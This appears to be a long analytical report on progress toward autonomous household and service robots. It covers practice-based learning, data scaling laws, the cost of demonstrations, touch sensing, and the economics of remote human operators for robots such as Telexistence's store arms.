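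Those specialists had practiced one kind of task at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice on some tasks makes a robot better at others. They started with the policy π0.5, which succeeded about 30 percent of the time at picking up household objects in simulated homes. In each of ten rounds, the policy attempted every training task 20 times, and the researchers then updated the system in one of several ways. The simplest was to train the policy further on its own successes. The others used a critic, a second network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to success. The critic either chose the best of 32 actions that the unchanged policy proposed or guided changes to the policy itself.

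With only one training task, practice tended to make the policy worse at picking up other objects. As the number of tasks grew, up to 144, the methods with a critic began to raise success in new rooms, by up to 58 percentage points, and with new objects, by up to 39 points. Training on successes alone helped far less. Varying the objects mattered more than varying the rooms, and practice transferred best between objects that require a similar grasp, such as spatulas and knives.

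Using the critic to change the policy made it much better at picking up forks but worse at picking up wine bottles. A company that updates robots already in people's homes would have to check that each update has not removed an old skill.

Learning from practice is promising for autonomy because the attempts need no operator, but it takes a great many of them. Ten rounds of 20 attempts at each of 144 tasks is 28,800 attempts. At a minute each, these would take a real robot 480 hours, and a person or machine would have to put the objects back and judge each result, which the simulator did automatically. The study also covered only grasping and lifting, and the researchers chose tasks at which the policy already succeeded some of the time. Practice can make occasional successes more frequent, but a robot that never succeeds has little to learn from, so it still needs demonstrations or some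 other way to get started.

### HomeBody and robots without new demonstrations

That other way may be a general AI model with no robot training. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project from Stanford and Caltech, uses OpenAI's Astra, a commercial vision-language model, to direct a humanoid. Astra chooses from a library of ready-made skills: walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, and opening a drawer and taking something out of it. It replaces the learned policy that usually sits between high-level reasoning and the robot's motor control.

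The robot begins by exploring a kitchen it has never seen. Astra picks the viewpoints, then uses the images and laser scans to build a simulated copy of the room, so the system has a record of things out of view. When given a request, Astra selects a skill and a target, receives a report of the result, and chooses again. In one demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags onto a kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons. In another, a person said they had forgotten their medicine, and the robot used its stored images to find the right drawer, took out the medicine and handed it over.

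The team collected no training data for that kitchen and trained no additional policy. If this works widely, the demand for teleoperated data would depend on how many skills a robot needs, not on how many homes it enters. Perhaps a few dozen skills would cover most tidying. HomeBody's library contains nothing like folding, scrubbing or chopping, which involve continuous contact with things that bend or slip. The published evidence is also thin. It covers two tasks in one kitchen, without a success rate, so it shows only that the approach can work. The clip of the robot taking an object from a drawer plays at 4 to 14 times normal speed.

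In *ATLAS*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a general model one video of a person doing a task. The system adapted the person's movements to the robot and the new object, and a pretrained motion controller carried them out. With no robot demonstrations, it succeeded in 87 of 90 simulated trials of three picking tasks, about as well as policies trained on 100 demonstrations per task. On a real humanoid picking three kinds of object off the floor, it succeeded 63 percent of the time when it could learn corrections as it went and 25 percent when it could not.

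*HITCH* (2026) used the same simulated benchmark. After learning to operate a humanoid on other tasks, its vision-language model completed about half the trials with no examples of the test tasks and 95 percent with five examples of each. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) left the general model unchanged and gave it an explicit, updatable description of how the robot's body moves. This raised the completion rate from 25 to 75 percent over 32 trials on real robots.

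Getting around a home seems to need the least human data. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) trained an Apple system in a thousand computer-generated homes. It then succeeded in 91 percent of 360 trials in six real environments that had not been mapped for it. The robot walked, sat down, crawled under tables and pushed boxes, but did little that required fingers. Undersea vehicles and Mars rovers also travelled autonomously well before they could handle objects autonomously.

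These projects weaken the link between hours of teleoperation and the date when robots become autonomous. A forecast that ties household robots to a certain number of recorded hours could be too late if general models supply much of the missing ability. But the link still holds in commercial practice. Figure used recordings of all three chores in its test, and Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes its partners in October 2026 still collecting demonstrations, training, testing and using the failures to decide what to record next.

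### Reliability over many steps

A robot that gets each step right 98 percent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes finishes a chore of 30 independent steps only about 55 percent of the time (0.98³⁰). To finish 95 percent of the time, it would have to cut its error rate by more than 90 percent, getting each step right about 99.8 percent of the time.

Recovery makes this much easier. Let *p* be the chance of success on each attempt at a step, and let *q* be the share of failures that the robot notices and can undo. If it gets one more try after such a failure, the chance of getting through the step rises from *p* to

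*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*

Over 30 steps, the whole chore then succeeds this often:

| Success per attempt | No recovery | Half of failures recoverable | All failures recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 45% | 93% |
| 98% | 55% | 74% | 99% |
| 99% | 74% | 86% | Over 99% |

A robot that succeeds 95 percent of the time and can always try again outperforms one that succeeds 99 percent of the time and cannot. Whether *q* is high depends on the job, since a robot can pick up a dropped sock but can't repair a broken egg. The robot also has to notice the failure. Ren and colleagues found that their system sometimes judged an empty grasp to be a success, so they had the general model review saved images and revise the check. Chen and colleagues name weak recovery as one reason the benchmark policies failed at long tasks.

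The assumption that steps fail independently is only approximate. In a real home, failures cluster around conditions such as a dark room or an unusual duvet. For the same average success rate per step, clustering raises the share of chores completed without a failure, but the robot almost never works in some households.

By the same arithmetic, if Figure's toy-tidying trials succeeded at the overall rate of 56 percent, with about 14 toys each, the robot handled each toy correctly about 96 percent of the time. Raising that to 99 percent would lift the success rate for the whole chore to 87 percent. Whole-job success can therefore climb quickly once single steps are fairly reliable, so a forecast that extends a straight line from earlier whole-job results could be too pessimistic. The last few percent may still come slowly, because the remaining failures are the rarest and strangest cases.

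### From trials to paid work

Laboratory trials show that software can now control robots through a wide range of household and workshop tasks without a human operator. They provide much less evidence of reliability, partly because they include so few attempts at each task. Ten trials per task, as in RoboDojo's real-world test, are too few to distinguish a robot with a 90 percent success rate from one with a 99 percent rate. Tests on eight gallbladders were likewise too few to establish a success rate for the surgical robot. To be reasonably confident that a robot fails less than once in a hundred jobs, testers would need about 300 consecutive jobs without a failure.

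Another reason is that staff put the objects back between trials, start the next attempt and decide when to stop. An employer would have to pay for that labor or automate it. Trials, like filmed demonstrations, are also too short to test durability. Success rates don't distinguish minor failures, such as a towel left on the floor, from serious ones, such as a cracked sink.

Comparisons with human speed are often missing as well. The π0.7 paper compares its policy's output per hour with that of earlier policies rather than with that of a person working by hand, so a reader cannot work out whether the robot would be cheaper than a worker. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) saw "a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable household work" for Helix 2.5.

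Companies have started to close that gap in narrower settings. One of Physical Intelligence's partners has an autonomous wheel loader filling dump trucks on a commercial site, and another had a robot smoothing metal parts after four days of work with the company's tools. A customer that packs orders told Physical Intelligence that newer models had raised its success rates and meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". The customer still has that team, and the team's workload is better evidence of autonomy than a success rate in a laboratory. Investors are betting on future sales. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion, although it had no revenue.

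## How much demonstration data is needed and what it leaves out

Companies record people operating robots because more recordings usually produce a better control policy. If researchers knew how much better, forecasters could use the growth of the data to estimate when robots will work autonomously. Several experiments have measured this relationship for a few tasks, and it is regular enough to help plan data collection. But variety matters more than volume, and extra recordings help little if they lack information the task requires.

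### How success grows with data

For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. Their demonstrators did the tasks themselves, using handheld grippers with cameras attached, rather than teleoperating a robot. In one of the two main tasks, the robot tilts a capped drink bottle over a mug and then sets the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on its pad. Testers gave points for each step, with 1 as a perfect score, and always used places or objects that were new to the policy.

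Lin and colleagues trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 objects, places, or pairs of a new place with a new object. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − score = β × *N*^(−α)

Here *N* is the number of objects, places or pairs. For the mouse task with pairs, the published scores give β ≈ 1.26 and α ≈ 0.68, so doubling *N* removes about 38 percent of the remaining shortfall. Across both tasks and all three kinds of variety, doubling *N* removes 28 to 44 percent.

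More demonstrations with the same objects in the same places soon stopped helping. With 64 objects in 16 places, scores leveled off at about 800 demonstrations, and 6,400 did no better. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend only 50 demonstrations for each pairing of an object with a place, for tasks of this difficulty. Following that advice, four people spent one afternoon collecting data on 32 pairings for each of two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. The resulting policies succeeded about 90 percent of the time in new places.

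The fitted law predicts that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99. At 50 demonstrations each, and at the pace of that afternoon, the same four people would need about 19 afternoons, not counting travel to 1,191 places. A company that wants one skill could manage this, but a home robot needs many. The prediction is fragile because it extrapolates to 37 times the largest number tested and rests on six data points. A line fitted to only the three largest training sets reaches 0.99 at about 175 pairs. The policy may also never reach 0.99 if some error remains however much data it gets, and Lin and colleagues say they had too few points to estimate that remaining error.

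A year later, a robotics company reported a similar law on a far larger scale. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and other workplaces. After further training on a particular task, the model's error followed

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α

where *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences in the first round of training, and *D*c and α are constants that Generalist fits for each task but did not print. The law held only for large models. A model with 1 billion weights soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

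*L* is the error in predicting a person's next action, which is a poor measure of whether a robot will succeed at a task. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, the policy with the lower prediction error (0.0049 against 0.0060) scored lower on the real robot (0.72 against 0.90). Generalist also tested real robots and found that success rates rose with more data, but its formula doesn't predict those rates.

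By April 2026 Generalist had more than 500,000 hours of data and a new model, GEN-1. After about an hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 averaged 99 percent success on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 had averaged 64 percent, and a model that skipped the first round of training had averaged 19 percent. GEN-1 also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without help. Unless the company picked its best run, that puts the failure rate for this task below about 1 in 600.

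More data can explain only a small part of this improvement. The average failure rate fell from 36 percent to 1 percent while the data roughly doubled. At the rates Lin and colleagues measured, doubling the data would have removed less than half of the failures. Generalist also used more computing power, let the robots practice, and changed how the model runs. Someone forecasting from hours of data alone would have expected much slower progress.

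### Data for precise tasks

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how the amount of data a policy needs changes as the task requires more precision. The main task was to put a square peg into a square hole in simulation, with a clearance of 4 to 10 millimeters. The demonstrations came from software that knew the exact position of every object.

At each clearance, the failure rate still fell as a power law of the number of demonstrations, but the exponent shrank from 0.72 at 10 millimeters to 0.19 at 4. Halving the failure rate therefore takes about 2.6 times as much data at 10 millimeters and 38 times as much at 4.

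To hold the success rate constant while the clearance shrinks, the number of demonstrations *N* has to follow

log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *P* is the clearance, *m* and *n* are fitted constants, and *c* is a limit, which was 2.35 millimeters for the peg. As *P* approaches *c*, the fraction grows without bound, and so does the data. If tightening the clearance from 10 to 7 millimeters doubles the data needed, this law implies that going from 7 to 4 multiplies it by about 25. The separate fits at each clearance suggest a milder jump of about seven times for a 50 percent success rate, so the steepness near the limit is uncertain.

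Under the law that Lin and colleagues found, more variety always helps somewhat, but under this one no amount of data gets the robot past *c*. Plugging in a charger requires much finer accuracy than 2.35 millimeters. The limit depends on the whole system, though, and Xu and colleagues lowered it by adding a wrist camera or using a better demonstrator. For precise work, a forecaster therefore has to ask about sensors and demonstrators before counting demonstrations. The study used neither touch sensors nor human demonstrators, so it does not give the limit for a real robot.

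### What AgiBot learned from 207,000 hours

The usefulness of an hour of recording also varies. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, published in November 2026 by a team at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, draws on records of 207,030 hours of collection and 20,253 task entries, along with smaller experiments.

Two companies that collect data for the same number of hours could end up with very different numbers of demonstrations, because an operator's speed depends on practice and on the controls. Six people who collected data continuously went from handling about 180 to 400 items an hour to 790 to 1,030 within five to seven weeks. Novices tend to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators overlap the movements. Operators who used hand controllers for every part of the robot took a median of 35.7 seconds to pick something up from the floor and put it on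 a table behind the robot. The median fell to 16.7 seconds when software positioned the waist and operators steered the base and head with a headset.

AgiBot's team also compared 25 two-armed robots, using computer models of their joints instead of physical trials. Whether an arm could reach a spot was a weak guide to whether it could work there. In a vertical slice through the shoulder, the humanoids' arms could reach 55 percent of the positions, but on average they could achieve only 41 percent of the tool angles tested. For arms mounted on a table, the figures were 91 and 75 percent. Letting the humanoid's shoulder shift by up to 15 centimeters, as a waist would, enlarged the area it could reach by 3.4 to 5.5 times. If a robot's body makes a movement awkward, its operator makes detours, and these end up in the training data.

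Policies copy inefficient movements in their demonstrations. The team trained the policy π0.5 on block-moving demonstrations, replacing up to 80 percent of them with versions that contained pauses and detours. The policy reproduced about 90 percent of the added distance and took 29 percent longer to finish. It still completed the task, so a company that checked only for success would have missed the problem.

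Missing information did more harm. The robot had to use its nearer hand to pick up a block that lay outside its view. When the operators already knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the trained policy chose the correct hand about half the time. When they first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. More demonstrations of the first kind would not have helped, because the robot's recordings didn't show where the block was.

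Most of these experiments used one policy, a few tasks and a few operators, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other robots. Still, the results are reason enough not to assume that two large datasets are equivalent just because they contain the same number of hours.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known comparison of robot data with text measures both in time. According to Goldberg (2025), *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for a robot as ChatGPT was trained on would take 100,000 years. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley who co-founded the package-sorting company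 Ambi Robotics, was arguing for another way to get the data and did not expect it to take that long.

AgiBot's 207,030 hours are about 24 years of continuous recording, so 100,000 years of data would still be more than 4,000 times as much. The time needed to collect that much depends almost entirely on whether the rate of collection grows. In late 2025 Generalist was collecting 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of recordings per year. At that rate, 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years to collect, but if the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11.

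The comparison also assumes that an hour of robot data is worth an hour of reading. In an hour, a robot recorded at 25 frames a second produces 90,000 pairs of observations and actions, while someone reading 250 words a minute covers 15,000 words. But neighboring frames are nearly identical, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a second hour with the same mug in the same kitchen adds very little.

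A robot also has less to learn than the comparison implies, because its policy can start from a model trained on web data. In Lin and colleagues' bottle task, a policy with a pretrained vision network scored 0.90, and the same design without pretraining scored 0.03. And a robot that folds laundry doesn't need data as broad as everything people have written.

Other differences make the gap larger than it looks. Unlike text, which any computer can use, robot recordings depend on a particular body. When AgiBot's team ran a policy on a robot whose joint sensors had a different zero point from those on the robot used to collect the data, all 30 trials failed. A home robot may also need to be more reliable than a chatbot, because a person can ignore a bad answer but can't undo a broken dish. The 4,000-fold figure therefore fairly compares the amounts of recording, but gives little idea of how much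 more a robot needs.

### Cheaper sources than teleoperation

Researchers look for alternatives to teleoperated demonstrations mainly because of cost, which they usually report as labor time. *λ0* (2026), a study from the Chinese company Alibaba, provides the most direct comparison, using two tasks: closing a laptop and pulling a curtain. One person wearing a camera and motion trackers needed 33 seconds of labor per demonstration, including setup and resets. Teleoperating a humanoid took two people a combined 141 seconds. At $20 an hour, labor for each demonstration would cost 19 cents with the wearable equipment and 78 cents with teleoperation.

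Human demonstrations were faster to record than robot demonstrations, but each one was less useful for training. Policies trained on 200 human demonstrations scored 53 percent on average, and policies trained on 50 robot demonstrations scored 60 percent. Each set took nearly two hours of labor, so the two methods were about equally effective per hour of work. Recording people also doesn't require a robot and can be done anywhere.

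Human recordings worked better as a supplement to robot demonstrations. The λ0 team recorded 500 hours of people tidying, cooking and carrying things, and used software to replace the people's arms with robot arms in the video. Adding these recordings to a fixed set of robot demonstrations raised the success rate on four real tasks from 22.5 to 62.5 percent. Each policy had only 40 trials, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the gain is too large to be chance.

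*AXIS* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects demonstrations from contributors who use a web browser to drive a simulated arm instead of a physical robot. They have recorded more than 50,000 demonstrations of 207 tasks. Training π0.5 on a quarter, half and all of this data raised its success rate on a separate simulated benchmark from 83.9 percent to 84.7, 85.7 and 88.8 percent. Training it on the same number of demonstrations from another simulated dataset lowered the rate to well below 83.9 percent, so a large dataset can also make a policy worse.

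Software can also multiply demonstrations inside a simulator. In *Point Bridge*, Haldar, Johannsmeier and colleagues (2026) started with a handful of human demonstrations per task and automatically adapted them to new object positions. They reduced both the simulated and the real scene to a set of 3D points, so the simulated images didn't have to look real. On six real tasks, the policies did up to 44 percent better than earlier methods when trained without any real robot data, and up to 66 percent better when trained with a little. The 3D points help with differences in appearance but not with Goldberg's main objection to simulation, that tiny errors in friction and contact can decide whether a robot holds a glass or drops it.

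Robots already doing paid work record data as a by-product. Goldberg reports that Ambi's sorting machines gathered 22 years of data in four years, and he expects such machines to close the gap by gradually moving on to related tasks. The data is nearly free but narrow, because a sorting machine handles many kinds of parcel but does only one job.

| Source | Human labor | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|
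| Teleoperated humanoid (*λ0*) | 141 seconds per demonstration | 60 percent average score from 50 demonstrations |
| People wearing a camera and trackers (*λ0*) | 33 seconds per demonstration | 53 percent average score from 200 demonstrations |
| Handheld grippers (Lin and colleagues) | About 18 seconds per demonstration, if the afternoon lasted four hours | About 90 percent success on two short tasks in new places |
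| Simulated arm in a browser (Zhao and colleagues) | Contributors' time; no robot needed | From 83.9 to 88.8 percent on a simulated benchmark |
| Demonstrations multiplied in simulation (Haldar and colleagues) | A handful of demonstrations per task | Up to 44 percent better than earlier methods, with no real robot data |
| Robots at work (Goldberg) | Little beyond running the robots | 22 years of data in four years; benefit to other tasks unmeasured |

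The tasks and scores differ too much to rank any rows except the first two. But several of these sources already supply useful data without a teleoperated robot, and Generalist built the largest dataset mentioned here from wearable devices, so hours of teleoperation are becoming a less complete measure of the data available for training robots.

### Brooks's objection about touch

Almost all of this data consists of images and movements. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that developers are collecting the wrong data, because human dexterity depends on touch and force. He singled out Figure and Tesla, which had said they would train humanoids on video of people. He predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Brooks has a stake in the question because his company sells wheeled warehouse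 robots.

His argument starts from the successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. In each case, he says, engineers already had good ways to record the signal and keep the parts that matter to people. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out how much of a voice they could discard before listeners stopped understanding it. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of several kinds, some of which detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip.

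Brooks cites as evidence two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. Brooks also cites his colleague Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos that robots trained by teleoperation achieve a precision of 1 to 3 centimeters. Even 1 centimeter only matches the loosest clearance in Xu and colleagues' peg test.

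AgiBot's experiments support the general form of the argument, since the policy whose input did not show the block had no basis for choosing which hand to use. They also give a rough idea of how much work the objection applies to. The team judged that 18.5 percent of its collection hours involved tasks that clearly need compliant control, in which the robot yields to the forces it meets. Another 38.7 percent, including folding and pressing, would benefit from it, and the remaining 43 percent may not need it. The proportions in ordinary manual work could be quite different, because companies tend to collect data on tasks their robots can already do.

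The best reply to Brooks is that robots have done a good deal without touch. A policy that relied on cameras clipped and cut the tubes of eight pig gallbladders, and π0.7, using simple two-finger grippers, succeeded at folding shirts about as often as expert operators did. The match film also fits this reply, because the woman still lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, though slowly and clumsily. However, she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with touch.

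It is harder to tell which side of this dispute GEN-1 supports. Packing phones with 99 percent success looks like the kind of dexterity Brooks had in mind. Generalist's announcement doesn't mention touch sensors, and a news item, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, describes the company's wearable pincers as capturing "micro-movements and visual information". The result counts strongly against Brooks, at least for that type of task, if the pincers record nothing else, but it supports him if they also measure grip force.

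Where researchers have added force sensing or feedback, it has usually helped. In AgiBot's tests, an experienced operator using force control succeeded in every trial of opening a door, wiping a whiteboard and carrying a box with two hands. With stiff position control, the success rates were 83, 80 and 87 percent, and the peak force on the door was more than three times as high. The operator stacked blocks successfully in every trial with either type of control. In Zhou and colleagues' household tests, operators also failed less often with force feedback. These results concern human operators, so they do not show how much a policy would gain from touch data. To find out, researchers would have to train the same policy on the same demonstrations with and without touch sensor readings.

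Engineering may also solve part of the problem. AgiBot's force control is conventional software that runs beneath the operator's commands, and it could run beneath a policy's commands too. The policy would decide where to push, and the controller would keep the force within bounds. This would help with doors and whiteboards but not with finding a coin in a pocket, where touch is the main source of information. Figure has put touch sensors in its newer humanoid's fingertips, which suggests it no longer considers video sufficient.

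Brooks is probably right about tasks that people do mainly by feel, but too pessimistic about tasks that a camera can capture, so forecasters should give separate dates for automating each kind.

### From data growth to dates

Even for tasks that cameras can follow, a curve that fits the data well may say little about when a robot will be reliable. The *λ0* team measured average progress through its four tasks after training on different amounts of human data:

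| Hours of human data | Average progress |
|---|---|
| 25 | 64.2% |
| 50 | 67.3% |
| 125 | 72.1% |
| 250 | 76.4% |
| 500 | 80.4% |

The λ0 team did not extrapolate from its five measurements, which are too few to justify a forecast. Two curves that both pass within about 1.2 percentage points of all five give very different results. If each doubling of the data adds the same number of percentage points, the best fit is about 3.8 points per doubling, and progress would reach 99 percent at about 16,000 hours. If the shortfall instead follows a power law, as it did for Lin and colleagues, progress would reach 99 percent only after more than a billion hours. At 10,000 hours a week, the first target is less than two weeks away and the second about 3,000 years.

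Measurements much closer to the target would narrow that range, because the two curves separate quickly beyond 500 hours. At 4,000 hours, the first curve gives progress of about 91 percent and the second about 87. Researchers should also count finished jobs in unfamiliar places instead of prediction errors or partial credit, and report how many different homes and objects the data covers as well as how many hours.

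Such a curve would apply only to one method and one set of sensors. GEN-1 improved far faster than its growth in data would suggest, so a forecast based on GEN-0's curve would have predicted too late a date. A forecast for plugging in chargers could predict a date that is much too early if the robot's cameras can't see the socket precisely enough. To allow for changes in method, researchers could retrain each year's best policy on the same old data and measure the improvement.

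Figure could build on its test in 30 rented homes by training policies on data from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 homes and running the same three chores with each policy. A forecaster would learn more from the results than from an announcement of another 100,000 hours of data.

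## Robots in service with remote human helpers

Several companies now sell the work of robots that depend on remote workers. In Japanese convenience stores and in robotaxis, software does most of the work and remote workers help occasionally, but in private homes they still do much of it. Teleoperation has allowed companies to sell a robot's work before its software was finished. It is harder to tell whether these robots are progressing toward full autonomy, because companies publish few figures on how often people help, and most of those figures cover a single point in time.

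### Two early attempts

In 2009 the research group Readybot revealed that people had partly controlled the cleaning robot in the videos it released in 2008. MIT Technology Review's *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant Robots* explains that the robot worked alone until it met something difficult, such as a cabinet door. It then sent a request over the internet to a supervisor, who used an ordinary mouse and monitor to pick a prepared script, adjust it or write a new one. The robot could clear a table, load a dishwasher, paint walls and wipe surfaces. Readybot's director, Tom Benson, argued that companies could deploy such robots much sooner because they would be cheaper and need little autonomy.

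Readybot's plan relied on one person supervising many robots, but its system ran only one real robot and up to nine simulated ones. Ten real robots in separate kitchens might still have overwhelmed operators who could switch among ten screens. The group was looking for partners to build more prototypes, and it doesn't seem to have launched a product.

Willow Garage, the California company that made the PR2 robot, tried something similar in 2012. *Outsource Your Chores Through a Robot Via the Heaphy Project* (carlos-31, 2012) describes a system by the company's Tim Field that let people help robots over the internet with chores such as emptying a dryer. Willow Garage tested the idea in its own office by hiring workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to drive PR2s around at the end of the day and collect mugs and dirty dishes.

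The experiment lasted less than a month, according to Newscana's *Cleaning bot operators get censored view of your home* (2014). Maya Cakmak, then an intern, recalled employees finding it creepy that "you'd have no idea who was on the other side." In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015), including Cakmak, attribute the experiment's end only partly to privacy.

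The robot's cost alone would have prevented the project from becoming a business. A PR2 sold for about $400,000, or $40 an hour over five years of full-time work, not counting the operator's wages. The US National Science Foundation awarded Willow Garage $124,971 to let one operator assist several robots in older people's homes, according to the grants database Grantome. The company closed in 2014, before the grant period ended. Neither project offered remote housework at a price customers might pay, so their failure is weak evidence against the idea.

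### How many robots one person can serve

Suppose each robot sends *h* requests for help per hour and each request takes an operator *τ* minutes. The robot then needs *hτ* minutes of help per hour. If an operator can be busy for a share *u* of the time, he or she has 60*u* minutes per hour to give, so the operator ratio is

*N* = 60*u* / (*hτ*)

If each robot makes two requests an hour, each request takes three minutes, and the operator is busy 70 percent of the time, *N* is 7. If each robot needs help once every five hours (*h* = 0.2), *N* rises to 70. Keeping two requests an hour but shortening each to 18 seconds also gives 70.

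Operators need some spare time because requests arrive irregularly. Suppose requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length. If one operator handled 70 of the less demanding robots, each robot would wait nearly six minutes on average for a three-minute fix. Ten operators sharing 700 robots would respond in under 15 seconds on average, because at least one of them is usually free. A startup with a few robots therefore needs more staff per robot than a large company with equally good robots to respond as quickly.

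The operator ratio also determines the cost of an hour of human-equivalent work, meaning as much as a person would do by hand in an hour:

cost = (*c* + *w* / *N*) / *s*

Here *c* is the robot's cost per hour, *w* is the operator's hourly wage and *s* is the robot's speed relative to a person.

The table illustrates this with a $50,000 robot that works at a third of human speed for 2,000 hours a year over five years, so *c* is $5 an hour. It compares operators who earn $20 an hour with operators who earn $1.80, roughly the top rate reported for remote robot operators in Manila.

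| Robots per operator | Cost at $20 an hour | Cost at $1.80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75.00 | $20.40 |
| 7 | $23.60 | $15.80 |
| 70 | $15.90 | $15.10 |
| No operator | $15.00 | $15.00 |

With the better-paid operators, going from one robot per operator to seven saves more than $51 per hour of robot work, while going from 70 robots per operator to no operator saves less than a dollar. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to make robots mostly autonomous but a weak one to remove the remaining human help, so forecasters should expect remote assistance to last long after it has stopped adding much to the price.

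Low operator wages further weaken the incentive to automate. A company paying remote operators $1.80 an hour could have them drive every robot continuously and still charge about as much as many American cleaners do. This supports Minsky's view that remote labor could be a lasting substitute for autonomy. But this example leaves out repairs, transport and on-site help, which can cost more than a remote operator.

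### Convenience stores in Japan

The most usable figures are for Telexistence, a Tokyo company whose robot arms refill drink refrigerators from behind. South China Morning Post's *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan* describes the arms as largely autonomous, with remote piloting as a fallback. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*, an extract from an October 2025 report by the news site Rest of World, reports that more than 300 stores have introduced the robots since 2022. Astro Robotics employees in Manila monitor them around the clock. When a robot drops a can, a worker may put on a headset and use joysticks to make the robot pick it up.

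Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, a summary of the same report, describes a staff of about 60 who intervene about 4 percent of the time and earn $250 to $315 a month. RoboHorizon's *Japan's Store Robots Get Human Pilots From Afar* (2025) and the French site Aruco add that each worker can monitor up to 50 robots.

These figures conflict if the robots need help 4 percent of the time. Fifty robots would then need two people helping constantly, and one person who is busy 70 percent of the time could serve only 17 or 18. RoboHorizon's wording, that the software fails in about 4 percent of cases, makes more sense. An operator who is busy 70 percent of the time and covers 50 robots has about 50 seconds an hour for each. If a rescue takes a minute and 4 percent of drinks need one, each robot can move about 21 drinks an hour, which is plausible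 for a slow machine that works day and night.

The size of the staff suggests that the usual ratio is well below 50 robots per person. If 60 people work 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at any moment. With one robot in each of 300 stores, that is about 21 robots per person. The ratio would be higher if some of the 60 do other work, such as training the software.

Even at the top of the pay range, the staff costs less than $19,000 a month, or about $63 per store. Halving the number of rescues would therefore save each store about $30 a month. Telexistence's progress could slow simply because its remote workers cost so little.

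The company moved from teleoperation toward autonomy, but it changed the robot as well as the software. Its first store robot, in 2020, was a humanoid that a person controlled remotely. The later machine is an arm on rails that does one job, so the company reduced its need for operators partly by choosing easier work. There is no earlier or later figure to compare with the 4 percent, so nobody outside the company can say whether the arm has improved since 2022.

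*FamilyMart's “physical AI” robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026) reports that FamilyMart will start installing the robots in all its stores in 2027. The chain expects them to cut the time employees spend stocking drinks by 70 percent. Online commenters were unimpressed, partly because an employee still has to load the shelf the robot takes drinks from. One who said they had worked with the robot complained that it often malfunctioned and that they had to use a tablet or call someone each time. A person who claimed to own two stores put the installation cost at 1.2 million yen, a year's profit for a store that earns 100,000 yen a month.

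The employee's anonymous complaint is weak evidence, but it points to a gap in the figures. The 4 percent may not include rescues by people in the store, which are also interventions.

The expansion will also test whether each remote worker can cover more stores. FamilyMart had about 16,000 stores when the South China Morning Post wrote about the robots. At today's staffing of 60 people for 300 stores, covering them all would take 3,200 remote workers. If FamilyMart covers most of its stores with a few hundred workers, either the robots need help less often or the operators have become much faster.

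### Delivery robots, robotaxis and a power cut

Delivery robots and robotaxis handle few objects, but they have put remote assistance into everyday use. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that wheeled robots have delivered food for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for nearly two years, at about 7 kilometers an hour. They write that the robots are reliable but occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. They don't report how often this happens or how many operators there are.

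*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes helpers who are less visible than the remote staff who advise Waymo's robotaxis. Through an app called Honk, Waymo pays people around $20 to go to a stranded car and do a simple task, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Others clean the cars and plug them in. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make money, since a taxi driver does all of this without extra staff.

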